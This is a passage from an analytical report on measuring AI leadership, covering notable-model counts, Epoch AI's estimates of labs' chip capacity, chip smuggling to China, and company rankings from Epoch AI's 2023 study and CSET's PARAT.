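The revision hardly affects the comparison between the two leading countries. The United States had 1.67 times as many notable models as China before the revision and 1.69 times as many after it. South Korea's total, however, rose by 60%.

The revision also raised the number of notable models in 2025 from 95 to 102, which turned a decrease from 98 in 2024 into an increase. The revised text still states that there were fewer than the year before. The totals for 2014 to 2024 did not change. The count for the most recent year is probably too low whenever a new edition comes out, as it is in databases of papers.

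Comparing totals from different editions causes a different mistake. The Next Web reported that China's total had doubled from 15 the year before, but Stanford HAI stated in the same edition that releases had fallen in every major region. The 15 probably came from the previous year's edition, before Epoch AI had added more of China's 2024 models. An analyst measuring a trend should take every year's total from the same copy of the database.

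장 reports that the AI Index 2024 listed no South Korean foundation models (large general-purpose models), although several companies there had built them. The South Korean government complained through its consulate in San Francisco. In June 2026 it opened an AI policy centre whose tasks include collecting data on Korean models for foreign analysts. This should make Korea's figures more accurate, but countries that do not do the same could fall behind in the rankings for that reason alone.

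### What compute shows about influence

Epoch AI describes training compute as a useful proxy for a model's capabilities. A very large training run also shows that the developer could get the chips, money and staff to complete it, which matters when assessing who can build the largest models. These are reasons to compare companies by their largest run, as *Who is leading in AI?* did in 2023.

The link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened since then. Developers now use reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models without this training. Two models with the same pretraining can therefore differ a lot in ability.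 Compute still matters, but reasoning models use more of it after pretraining and each time they answer a question, and an estimate based on $6ND$ leaves much of that out.

Better data can also make up for a model's smaller size. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, and credits this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. These results don't show that the two models are equally capable overall, but they do show that a ranking by size can differ greatly from a ranking by performance.

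In July 2026 the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state institute, tried to measure efficiency directly by dividing models' scores on an intelligence index by their training compute. It found that leading Chinese models were on average 30.4% more efficient than leading American ones, as reported by 刘 (2026) in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*.

This ratio of score to compute can favour smaller models even when they are no better designed. Suppose scores rise by ten points with each tenfold increase in compute, so that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 50 and one trained with 10²⁶ scores 60. The smaller model gets more than eight times as many points per FLOP, although both follow the same pattern. The reported gap is only 30%, so the institute may have compared models of similar size or adjusted its compute figures. That gap is also small compared with the possible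 error in even one Confident estimate, and most of the leading American developers no longer publish the details needed for a good estimate. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that Chinese models are more efficient, though they may well be.

Influence also depends on whether people use a model. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) studied about 1,500 open models, which anyone can download and adapt. They tracked downloads from Hugging Face and how many new models other developers built from each one. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026. Over the same period, the largest known training runs were American.

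Download counts are biased because automated systems can fetch the same model many times, and customers of OpenAI or Anthropic use closed models without downloading anything. The number of models that others build from an open model is probably better evidence of its influence on research, because each time a developer chose to work with it. To help count these derived models, analysts can use the base-model field that Epoch AI has filled in for 709 models in its database of training compute.

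## How an organisation's total computing capacity is estimated

Developers seldom disclose the compute used for a single training run, and the final run is only part of what their chips are used for. Researchers first test ideas in many smaller runs, and after release the developer needs chips for inference, which means running the model to answer users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs, and that other laboratories follow the same pattern. An estimate based only on finished models will therefore miss most of the compute used for research.

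Analysts therefore also estimate total computing capacity, meaning all the chips an organisation can use on a given date. Most of the public estimates again come from Epoch AI, which launched several linked datasets in 2026.

### One unit for many kinds of chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei make AI chips of very different speeds, so a simple count of chips would be misleading. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) instead uses the H100-equivalent, or H100e, based on Nvidia's H100 chip. For each type of chip $i$, the analyst multiplies the number of chips $n_i$ by their peak speed $p_i$ relative to an H100:

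$$\text{H100e} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{p_i}{p_{\text{H100}}}$$

The chip speeds are the manufacturers' figures for 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format. An Nvidia H100 can do 1,979 trillion of these operations per second. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100 equivalents (H100e), an Nvidia B200 as 2.5 and a Huawei Ascend 910C as 0.76.

These are peak speeds, which chips seldom reach in use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses operations per second but cautions against relying on that measure alone.

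### What goes into the datasets

| Dataset | Main evidence | Route to H100e | Example of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Earnings reports, company statements, analysts, press | Revenue divided by price gives the number of chips | AMD chips sold by end of 2024: 441,000–674,000 |
| Chip owners | Sales data and large buyers' purchases | Chips of each type, weighted by speed | Google, end of 2025: 4.25–5.85 million |
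| Chip users | Power capacity, cloud spending, financial filings | Power or spending converted to chips | Google DeepMind, end of 2025: 1.01–2.55 million |
| Data centres | Satellite images, company statements, official notices | Cooling equipment gives power, and power gives chips | Huawei Horinger, 2026: 36,000–141,000 |
| Chip imports | Customs records and domestic production | Trade and production give each country's share | Chips smuggled to China through 2025 (a separate estimate): 290,000–1.6 million |
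| AI companies | Revenue, funding, staff, compute spending | Spending divided by rental price | Anthropic, end of 2024: 145,000–298,000 |

Sales estimates are the foundation for much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, Epoch AI works from quarterly revenue and estimated prices, then compares the result with the company's statement that it had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell chips by October 2025. (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell is its successor.)

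After it is sold, a chip can spend months in transit, in storage or in a half-built data centre before it starts running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, which implies that only about 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were in operation. The delay has such a large effect because the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

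Spending is easier to convert. If a company rents all its chips, its capacity is roughly

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{annual spending}}{\text{price per H100e-hour} \times 8{,}760}$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 an hour, that would rent about 209,000 H100e.

Customs records are harder to use because customs codes were not designed to separate AI chips from other electronics. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processors and controllers as a stand-in for AI chips and counts $304 billion of imports for 2023, but that code also covers processors unrelated to AI. Waugh's *Trade in AI-Related Products* uses a language model to sort the much more detailed US codes and finds that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. But this category covers anything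 used to build or run AI infrastructure, so its dollar value doesn't show how many chips were imported.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

The best-documented estimate is for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into an estimated number of chips in three steps.

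The disclosed 1.9 GW is probably "IT power", the most that the computing equipment can draw, but there is perhaps a one-in-ten chance that it also includes cooling and other overheads. Allowing for this, for rounding and for other errors in the disclosure gives a central estimate of 1,950 megawatts (MW) of IT power.

The next step is to work out which chips use that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year match what Nvidia was selling shortly before. This implies about 148 Hopper chips for every 100 Blackwells at the end of 2025.

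Finally, it converts power to speed. With its share of the server and other equipment, a Hopper chip draws about 1,453 watts and counts as 1 H100e. A Blackwell draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53. The group of 248 chips therefore provides 401 H100e and draws 424 kilowatts, or about 945 H100e per megawatt:

$$1{,}950 \times 945 \approx 1.84 \text{ million H100e}$$

The full model gives 1.74 million, probably because it also includes OpenAI's older A100 chips, which do less work per watt. The 90% interval is 1.25–2.19 million.

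Epoch AI also estimated the total from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, and got 1.64 million. The two methods share few assumptions, so their agreement is good support for the result. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000.

### How the leading laboratories compare

These are Epoch AI's estimates for 31 December 2025:

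| Laboratory | Median H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and DeepMind's estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and the laboratory's estimated share |
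| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX filings and satellite images |

OpenAI and DeepMind are too close to rank by computing capacity. Google's total is fairly well known, but DeepMind's share of it could be from about a third to two-thirds. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. This helps only a little, because the cloud business also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for companies. Estimates for Meta have a similar problem, since the company uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements.

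The figure for Anthropic comes from OpenAI, a rival with an obvious reason to understate it. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests an even smaller fleet, but cheaper chips from Amazon and Google or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Physical evidence fits the 1.4 GW figure better. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e by then, and Anthropic was renting other chips as well.

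The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI article from May 2026, estimates that roughly 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold. These laboratories therefore used a little under 40% of the operating stock.

The order may have changed since. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its compute spending is growing fourfold each year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. OpenAI's president has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, so Anthropic has probably narrowed the gap. The dataset on chip users does not yet cover any Chinese developer.

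### Inferring a data centre's chips from its cooling towers

When a company discloses little, analysts can start with overhead images of its data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) takes this approach to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. AI servers need more cooling than ordinary ones because they produce far more heat. Satellite images showed many cooling towers in the South and West zones but few in the North, so Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone. They used the type, size and number of cooling units on the four remaining finished buildings to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated that the buildings could support 286 MW of IT power.

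Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists, by date, the evidence for which buildings were running. One building had coloured traces around its cooling fans in June 2025, which appear when the fans are turning, and what looked like water vapour above its towers in March 2026. A second had moving fans and parked cars in May 2026, and a third had moving fans in August. The fourth showed no sign of operation, although a local government notice recorded a completion filing in September. Epoch AI expects it to open in December.

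The buildings are probably not full, so Epoch AI multiplied their capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider district. That leaves about 170 MW for the three working buildings. Cottier and Bye estimated which chips these buildings contain from estimates of what Huawei was selling four months before each one opened. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs provide about 80,000 H100e, and the older chips bring the total to 81,000.

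The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a factor of almost four. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times the central estimate. If the Colossus figure is exact, Horinger could have from 3% to 12% of its capacity, so the exact 7% in the report's headline deserves little weight. Even at 12%, Horinger would be far smaller than Colossus 2.

Cottier and Bye also point out that their estimate would account for only 11% of the 910Cs sold. This shows that the figure is possible but hardly confirms it, because they used the same sales data to make the estimate.

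Comparing Huawei and OpenAI by power alone would have been misleading, because Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt and OpenAI's fleet has about 890. An analyst who assumed that Huawei used American chips would have overestimated its compute by almost a factor of two.

### The United States and China

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises the customs-based dataset, launched on 27 October 2026. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

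Lists of known data centres are less suited to comparing countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which supplied data for an earlier Epoch AI dataset, covered an estimated 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses such data but treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned sites.

Smuggling is the largest known gap in the customs data. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's implied total of roughly two million. If the estimate for China's other chips is right, the range of estimates for smuggled chips would put China's share of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide between 8% and 15%. The United States would be far ahead even if China's share were 15%.

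Evidence of chip smuggling comes mainly from indictments and journalism, and partly from trade statistics. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the mismatch, but countries also classify goods differently and may disagree about where a shipment came from. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites another estimate, of over 450,000 smuggled chips in the same two years. That figure is in chips, not H100e, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

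Chinese companies can also use chips outside China. US export controls generally allow them to rent these chips, and Epoch AI leaves foreign data centres with Chinese customers out of its smuggling estimate. Other chips may not be in use yet. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. An H200 counts as one H100e, so that stockpile would be almost as large as the central estimate for smuggling.

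### Owner, operator, tenant and user

Different companies can own a chip, run the building that houses it, rent its capacity and use the model running on it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* covers only ownership. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used.

Crediting SpaceX's own AI laboratory, SpaceXAI, with all the computing capacity SpaceX owns would badly overstate the laboratory's capacity. SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 and 2 data centres, which had about 1.4 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by mid-2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that this left SpaceXAI around 1.1 million H100e, which may be too high because Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 is unknown. Google, which itself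 rents chips to Anthropic, then agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October, probably another 280,000 H100e.

The estimate also depends on when a tenancy began. Epoch AI's table of the world's largest data centres over time lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 from September 2024, about 20 months before Anthropic became the tenant. The column evidently shows the current user, so it can't be used to establish who used a data centre in the past.

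These contracts also show a weakness in estimates based on spending, which depend on the assumed rental price. Google's payments of $920 million a month work out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour, whereas Epoch AI assumed $1.34 for Meta's rentals at the end of 2025. At the lower price, Google's payments would imply about 940,000 H100e, more than three times the likely figure.

It is easy to count the same chips twice. Adding Google's fleet to Anthropic's would double-count the chips that Anthropic rents from Google, so a total should include only owners or only users. For country totals, the analyst has to subtract smuggled chips from the first buyer's location before adding them to China. Re-exports can also cause double counting. Waugh finds that Mexico is a key market for both American imports and American exports of AI-related products, so some equipment may cross the border more than once.

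Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which makes the two companies' computing capacity harder to compare. Epoch AI counts the chips used for this in Anthropic's total, where they make up roughly 10%, because Anthropic pays for them. It leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, which could equal up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. On the published medians, OpenAI has 1.5 times Anthropic's capacity. Excluding such chips for both companies would raise the ratio to about 1.6, and including them for both could raise it to 1.8.

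A data centre's location does not show who controls its compute. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish activities linked to companies headquartered in a country from those on its territory, and warn that neither connection alone establishes government control. A data centre in Malaysia with American chips and a Chinese tenant would count towards Malaysia under the territorial rule and another country under the headquarters rule.

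Even when a data centre's tenant is correctly identified, it may use the chips for something other than research. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research, including training. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training that year, so the two companies probably differed less in research capacity than in total capacity. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, all for inference. Counting that site as training capacity would be wrong for now, but DeepSeek could change its plans, and satellite images would not show the difference.

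## Ranking companies with several kinds of record

Different companies often rank first in papers, patents, models and chips, so some analysts compare companies on several measures side by side. *Who is leading in AI?*, which Ben Cottier, Tamay Besiroglu and David Owen of Epoch AI published in 2023, compared 23 companies and relied on many manual corrections. CSET's PARAT, a public website, covered almost 700 companies using a mostly automated process until it closed in May 2026.

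### The 2023 comparison

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen compared companies by papers, citations, number of authors, largest training runs and the technical ideas used in later models. Their data stop on 1 June 2023, so the results are out of date. The largest training run they knew of was for GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. xAI's Grok 4 has since used about 25 times as much compute.

#### Choosing the companies

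The team first needed a shortlist. For each company, they counted citations among the 100,000 most-cited AI works in OpenAlex, and entries in Epoch AI's list of notable systems. Citations run to many thousands and notable systems to a few dozen at most, so adding the raw numbers would have made the systems irrelevant. The team instead turned each count into a standard score, which is the distance from the average measured in standard deviations, and added the two:

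$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x} + \frac{y - \bar{y}}{\sigma_y}$$

Here $x$ is a company's citations and $y$ its number of notable systems. The bars mark averages, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

Suppose the average company has 10,000 citations and five notable systems, with standard deviations of 20,000 and five. A small laboratory with 5,000 citations and 25 systems scores −0.25 + 4 = 3.75. A large company with 50,000 citations and no notable systems scores 2 − 1 = 1. Both score above average overall despite being below average on one count, which is why the team used two. OpenAI was too small to qualify on citations alone, and SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, had publicised too few of its systems to qualify on the system count.

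The team kept the top 25 companies, a cut-off they call somewhat arbitrary, then dropped two that had qualified because of a single outlier. The remaining 23 include Xerox and Netflix but not ByteDance or Anthropic. A list that depends on accumulated citations favours older companies, so Anthropic, founded in 2021, had little chance of making it. The team did include Anthropic when comparing training runs.

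#### What the team found

The final dataset had 66,175 papers published since 2010. The team counted the citations each paper received in its year of publication and the next three years. They treated DeepMind as separate from Google because it had long operated with considerable independence.

Google and Microsoft had the most papers and the most citations. OpenAI had the fewest papers of the 23 companies, but its papers averaged 125 citations, compared with 43 for Google and 23 for Microsoft. OpenAI also led in yearly citations per author, with 96. DeepMind had 47, SenseTime 37 and Microsoft 26. Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth by number of papers, but received far fewer citations per author than Google or Microsoft.

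A newcomer could catch up quickly in training compute. The compute used in Google's largest training run grew about ten-million-fold in 11 years, while OpenAI's and Meta's grew about a million-fold in six. Two years after its founding, Anthropic used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Claude 2, not far behind the 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Google's PaLM 2.

To measure adopted ideas, the team took a list of techniques from a survey of large language models, traced each to the earliest paper they could find, and checked which of the ten largest well-documented language models used it. They found 26 techniques that had at least one company author and were used in at least one of these models. Examples include the transformer and instruction tuning, which trains a model further on examples of instructions and good responses.

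| Company | Techniques introduced | Adoptions in the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Google, without DeepMind | 14 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 |

Google's lead is large enough that some debatable choices would not change it, but the order of OpenAI and Meta could change. Meta would have passed OpenAI if the team had left out one debatable technique, prompting a model with examples of a task. The choice of models probably also put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Six of the ten models came from Google, DeepMind or Meta, which could earn credit by using their own techniques. None came from OpenAI, partly because it had disclosed too little about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the team to include them.

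### Repairing the data

Many of these results depended on corrections to OpenAlex. The team describes each correction, so the study is a useful record of what can go wrong when ranking individual companies.

#### OpenAI's missing papers

OpenAlex labelled 81 works with OpenAI as an institution, but the team found 236 when they searched the affiliation text for "OpenAI" or "Open AI". For DeepMind, OpenAlex labelled 801 works, and the text search found 1,182. Using only the labels would have given about two-thirds of the DeepMind works found by text search, but only one-third of OpenAI's.

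The text search still missed the GPT-3 paper, one of OpenAI's most important, because its record did not mention OpenAI. The team therefore collected the titles on OpenAI's research page and looked for similar titles in OpenAlex. In the matching records, they counted an author as affiliated with OpenAI if the affiliation text named the company or the author had listed it on another paper in the dataset. For GPT-3, this restored only some of the missing affiliations.

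The repair added 82 works, for a total of 163. OpenAI's citations rose from about 13,000 to 20,000, which moved it up just one place. The missing papers had inflated its yearly citations per author, which fell from 163 to 96 because the average number of authors found each year almost doubled, from 16 to 31.

The team reports a 41% fall in citations per author, but those totals imply a fall of only about a fifth, since citations rose by roughly half while the number of authors almost doubled. The figures differ because the team calculates the ratio for each year and then averages the years. This method is much more sensitive to one badly recorded year than dividing total citations by total authors. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 citations in each of two years, with five recorded authors in the first and 45 in the second. Its yearly ratios are 400 and 44, which average 222. If the analyst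 then finds 15 missing authors from the first year, the average drops to 72. Dividing total citations by total authors gives 80 before the correction and 62 after it.

#### Wrong names and a famous reprint

OpenAlex had consistently labelled SenseTime as "Group Sense". About 98% of the works under that label named SenseTime in their affiliation text, so the team renamed it. Otherwise, they could have missed the one Chinese company that did well on citations per author.

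The most damaging single record was a reprint of the AlexNet paper, which described an image-recognition model that helped start the deep learning boom. The original 2012 paper had no company authors. A journal reprinted it in 2017, when one of the authors, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI, and OpenAlex credited the reprint to the company. OpenAlex also mixed up the authors' affiliations, listing Sutskever at Google and Geoffrey Hinton at OpenAI. The team removed the reprint, which had 18,199 citations, almost as many as they had counted over a shorter period for all 163 of OpenAI's papers.

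They also merged labels for different offices of the same company, such as "Microsoft (United States)" and "Microsoft Research (United Kingdom)", partly because the separate labels were unreliable. For example, OpenAlex had assigned one well-known computer vision paper to "Meta (Israel)", though its Meta author had no known connection to that office.

#### Duplicate papers and authors

About 14% of the works on the team's first list were duplicates with the same title, often because a paper had appeared in more than one place. The team kept only the version with the most citations. This prevents double counting, but it can discard citations to the other version. If 300 papers cite a preprint and 200 different papers cite the conference version, the team counts 300 citations instead of 500.

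They also removed repeated author names within the same company and year. These made up about 2% of all authors, but 3–6% at Chinese companies. Some of the removed names may have belonged to different people with the same name. Such mistakes would lower a company's author count and raise its citations per author, so they cannot explain why most Chinese companies scored poorly on that measure.

Two checks of the remaining data were encouraging. Of 128 company papers on arXiv that described systems in Epoch AI's database, 125 were in the dataset. On average, 9% of a company's works lacked the team's keywords in their affiliation text, and the highest rate was 22%, for Uber. Most of the works without keywords had no affiliation text. The company label could still be right when the keywords were missing. For example, one paper that OpenAlex correctly assigned to IBM named only the "T.J. Watson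 Research Center".

#### Two databases, two citation counts

The team then compared citation counts from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar for the 42,255 papers they could match by DOI. Among papers with at least one citation in OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar's count was 1.9 times as high on average. The median was 1.4, so a minority of papers with very large differences raised the average.

The ratio also varied between companies, averaging 4.2 for OpenAI and 1.4 for Xerox. The last column below shows each company's average citations per paper multiplied by its ratio. This adjustment is rough because the ratios are averages across papers and do not cover the whole dataset.

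| Company | Papers | Average citations, OpenAlex | Semantic Scholar ratio | Rough adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 | 4.2 | 525 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 | 3.6 | 328 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 | 1.9 | 106 |
| Google | 10,094 | 43 | 2.1 | 90 |
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 | 2.0 | 46 |
| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 | 2.0 | 38 |

The adjustment doesn't change the companies' order by average citations, as the team says, but it moves OpenAI ahead of Baidu in total citations. In OpenAlex, Baidu's papers have about 36,000 citations and OpenAI's about 20,000. After the adjustment, OpenAI has about 86,000 and Baidu about 73,000.

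Nobody has established which database's citation counts are more accurate. The team thought the loss of Microsoft Academic Graph in 2021 was too recent to explain the whole difference. Semantic Scholar may find more real citations, or it may count some that do not exist or count the same one twice. It may also combine citations to a preprint with those to the published version. That could explain why the gap is so wide for OpenAI and DeepMind, whose papers people often read as preprints.

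### Which findings held up

The team repeated the comparison with different citation windows and then divided the period in two.

| Change | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Count citations for one year after the publication year, not three | The five companies with the most citations | Intel fell from 6th to 8th, and Alibaba rose from 11th to 9th |
| Count all citations to date | The order of the top six | Tencent fell from 7th to 9th, and Baidu rose from 13th to 11th |
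| Separate 2010–16 from 2017–23 | Google and Microsoft had the most citations in both periods | Tencent's citations per author rose from under 10 to over 30 |

The findings held up where the gaps between companies were large. Correcting OpenAI's record cut its citations per author by 41%, but the corrected figure was still twice DeepMind's. Google and Microsoft were so far ahead in total citations that they stayed in the top two whichever window was used. Companies in the middle of the table were close enough that a different window could move them two places. Even the gap between Google and Microsoft was no longer statistically significant when the team counted all citations to date.

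The finding about Chinese companies holds for Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei in both halves of the period, but from 2017 Tencent received about as many citations per author as Microsoft. The team suggested that the low scores might reflect a gap in talent. That is only one possible explanation, and the team acknowledged that much Chinese research falls outside the papers they studied. Tencent, for example, had received more patents since 2010 than Microsoft or Google.

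The team gave every company on a paper full credit and argued that this mattered little because only 3.6% of the papers involved more than one of the shortlisted companies. The argument is convincing for papers that companies wrote together, but it does not cover papers written with universities, where fractional counting could still have changed the results.

### PARAT

*Exploring CSET's PARAT* (Abdulla, 2022) introduced the first version of the Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker (PARAT), which CSET already offered. A rebuilt version followed in June 2024. In its launch post, the Emerging Technology Observatory invited users to ask how much research Anthropic or General Motors had released, or how Walmart's AI workforce compared with Google's. *Tracking AI-Related Activities in the Private Sector* (Makaryan, 2024) reported that PARAT covered 690 companies, including start-ups and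 large technology companies.

PARAT covered the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and other companies that CSET chose for its own research or at users' request. CSET's *PARAT*, an introduction to the tool, explains that there is no single correct definition of an "AI company". CSET left users to decide from the data how active each company was in AI.

#### How CSET linked the records

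The software could run automatically because staff had prepared the company records by hand. They wrote name patterns that matched patents to companies and recorded each company's identifiers in other databases, including ROR for research and LinkedIn for employees. The identifiers linked a company to its records in sources that used them, and the name patterns did so in sources that did not.

ETO believed it had credited the work of most significant subsidiaries to their parent companies, either through its own lists or because a source had already combined the records. It took papers from CSET's merged corpus and gave every company on a paper full credit for it.

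The results appeared side by side, with a separate rank for each measure. These are some of the companies in a December 2024 version of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, with their ranks among 691 companies in brackets. Papers and patent filings cover ten years.

| Company | AI papers | AI patents filed | AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 11,213 (1) | 4,387 (6) | 5,924 (5) |
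| Microsoft | 10,706 (2) | 4,146 (7) | 5,598 (6) |
| IBM | 7,978 (3) | 9,135 (3) | 6,536 (4) |
| Tencent | 4,915 (4) | 10,493 (2) | 1,010 (38) |
| Alibaba | 4,316 (6) | 2,164 (15) | 409 (118) |
| Amazon | 4,026 (7) | 1,988 (17) | 15,009 (1) |
| Meta | 3,032 (10) | 1,072 (27) | 1,902 (18) |

A company's rank depends on which record is used. Amazon is first for AI workers and 17th for patents, while Tencent is second for patents and 38th for workers. Patent rankings also depend on whether filed or granted patents are counted. Tencent had filed more AI patents than IBM, but Semafor's *America's emerging AI leaders* (2024) reports that IBM had 6,079 granted AI patents from 2013 to 2023 and Tencent had 3,693.

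#### Counting staff through LinkedIn

The workforce figures came from public LinkedIn profiles. Revelio Labs, a data company, identified each person's employer and sorted jobs into 1,000 roles. To count the people who might plausibly work with AI, CSET's researchers included those in 111 highly technical roles, such as software engineer, and those in 26 less technical roles who had a technical degree.

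"AI workers" were a narrower group. They had to work in data science or technical research and hold a suitable degree. The degree had to be in computer science, computer engineering or electrical engineering if the job required an undergraduate degree, and related to AI if the job required a PhD. This rule keeps out many people who only work near AI, but it also excludes some who build it, such as a technical researcher whose only degree is in physics.

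The staff figures are close to useless for Chinese companies. LinkedIn is blocked in China, although a local version operated from 2021 to 2023. The table shows more than ten AI papers for each AI worker at Alibaba, compared with about two at Alphabet and one for every four workers at Amazon. Alibaba's ratio is probably so high because most of its researchers have no LinkedIn profile. The Emerging Technology Observatory left staff out of its own comparison of American and foreign companies for this reason.

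Workforce data show recent hiring, while patents take years to show what the new staff invented. But CSET last updated the staff figures in late 2024, so the final version of the dataset had lost much of this advantage.

#### Stated limits and closure

The Emerging Technology Observatory warns in its user guide that PARAT "isn't an overall ranking system" and asks users not to treat the companies in it as a representative sample of the industry. Saying that one company has more AI papers than 90% of those in PARAT would mean little, because the result depends on which companies CSET happened to include. The Observatory also warns that delays in paper and patent data particularly affect new companies.

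PARAT closed on 11 May 2026. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT* explains that maintaining a growing set of tools required difficult choices, and that the team wanted to concentrate on its other tools. These include a map of science and a collection of AI laws and policies, but none directly replaces PARAT.

The underlying dataset is still available in *CSET Private-Sector AI Indicators* (Melot, Arnold and colleagues), and the code is public. The last update was on 14 October 2025. The hand-made list of names, identifiers and subsidiaries may be the most useful part for anyone building a successor.

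### How weights decide a combined ranking

Readers usually want one list, so analysts often combine several measures into a composite score. They first put the measures on a common scale, then multiply each by a weight and add the results:

$$S = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_k m_k$$

Here $m_1$ to $m_k$ are a company's scores on the $k$ measures, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_k$ add up to 1.

Suppose company A scores 80 out of 100 for papers and 40 for patents, while company B scores 50 and 80. With equal weights, B leads by 65 to 60. If papers count for 70% of the score, A leads by 68 to 59. The two companies tie when papers count for about 57%. The right weight depends on what the analyst wants to know, and no fact about the companies can settle it.

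Researchers at Georgetown University built such an index for the S&P 500 about three months after PARAT's relaunch, despite the warning in the user guide. Semafor reported that IBM ranked first, Amazon second and Alphabet third. Wells Fargo and two other banks ranked just below the top ten, Ford was 18th and Walmart was 23rd. Semafor called the index a list of AI leaders but did not give the weights.

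PARAT's December 2024 figures show how much a company's rank can depend on the weights. In the table below, each company's score on a measure is a percentage of the highest American figure for that measure. Amazon, for example, scores 100 for AI workers and 36 for papers.

| Weights for papers, patents and workers | IBM | Alphabet | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | **72** | 62 | 59 | 53 |
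| 60%, 20%, 20% | 71 | **77** | 74 | 46 |
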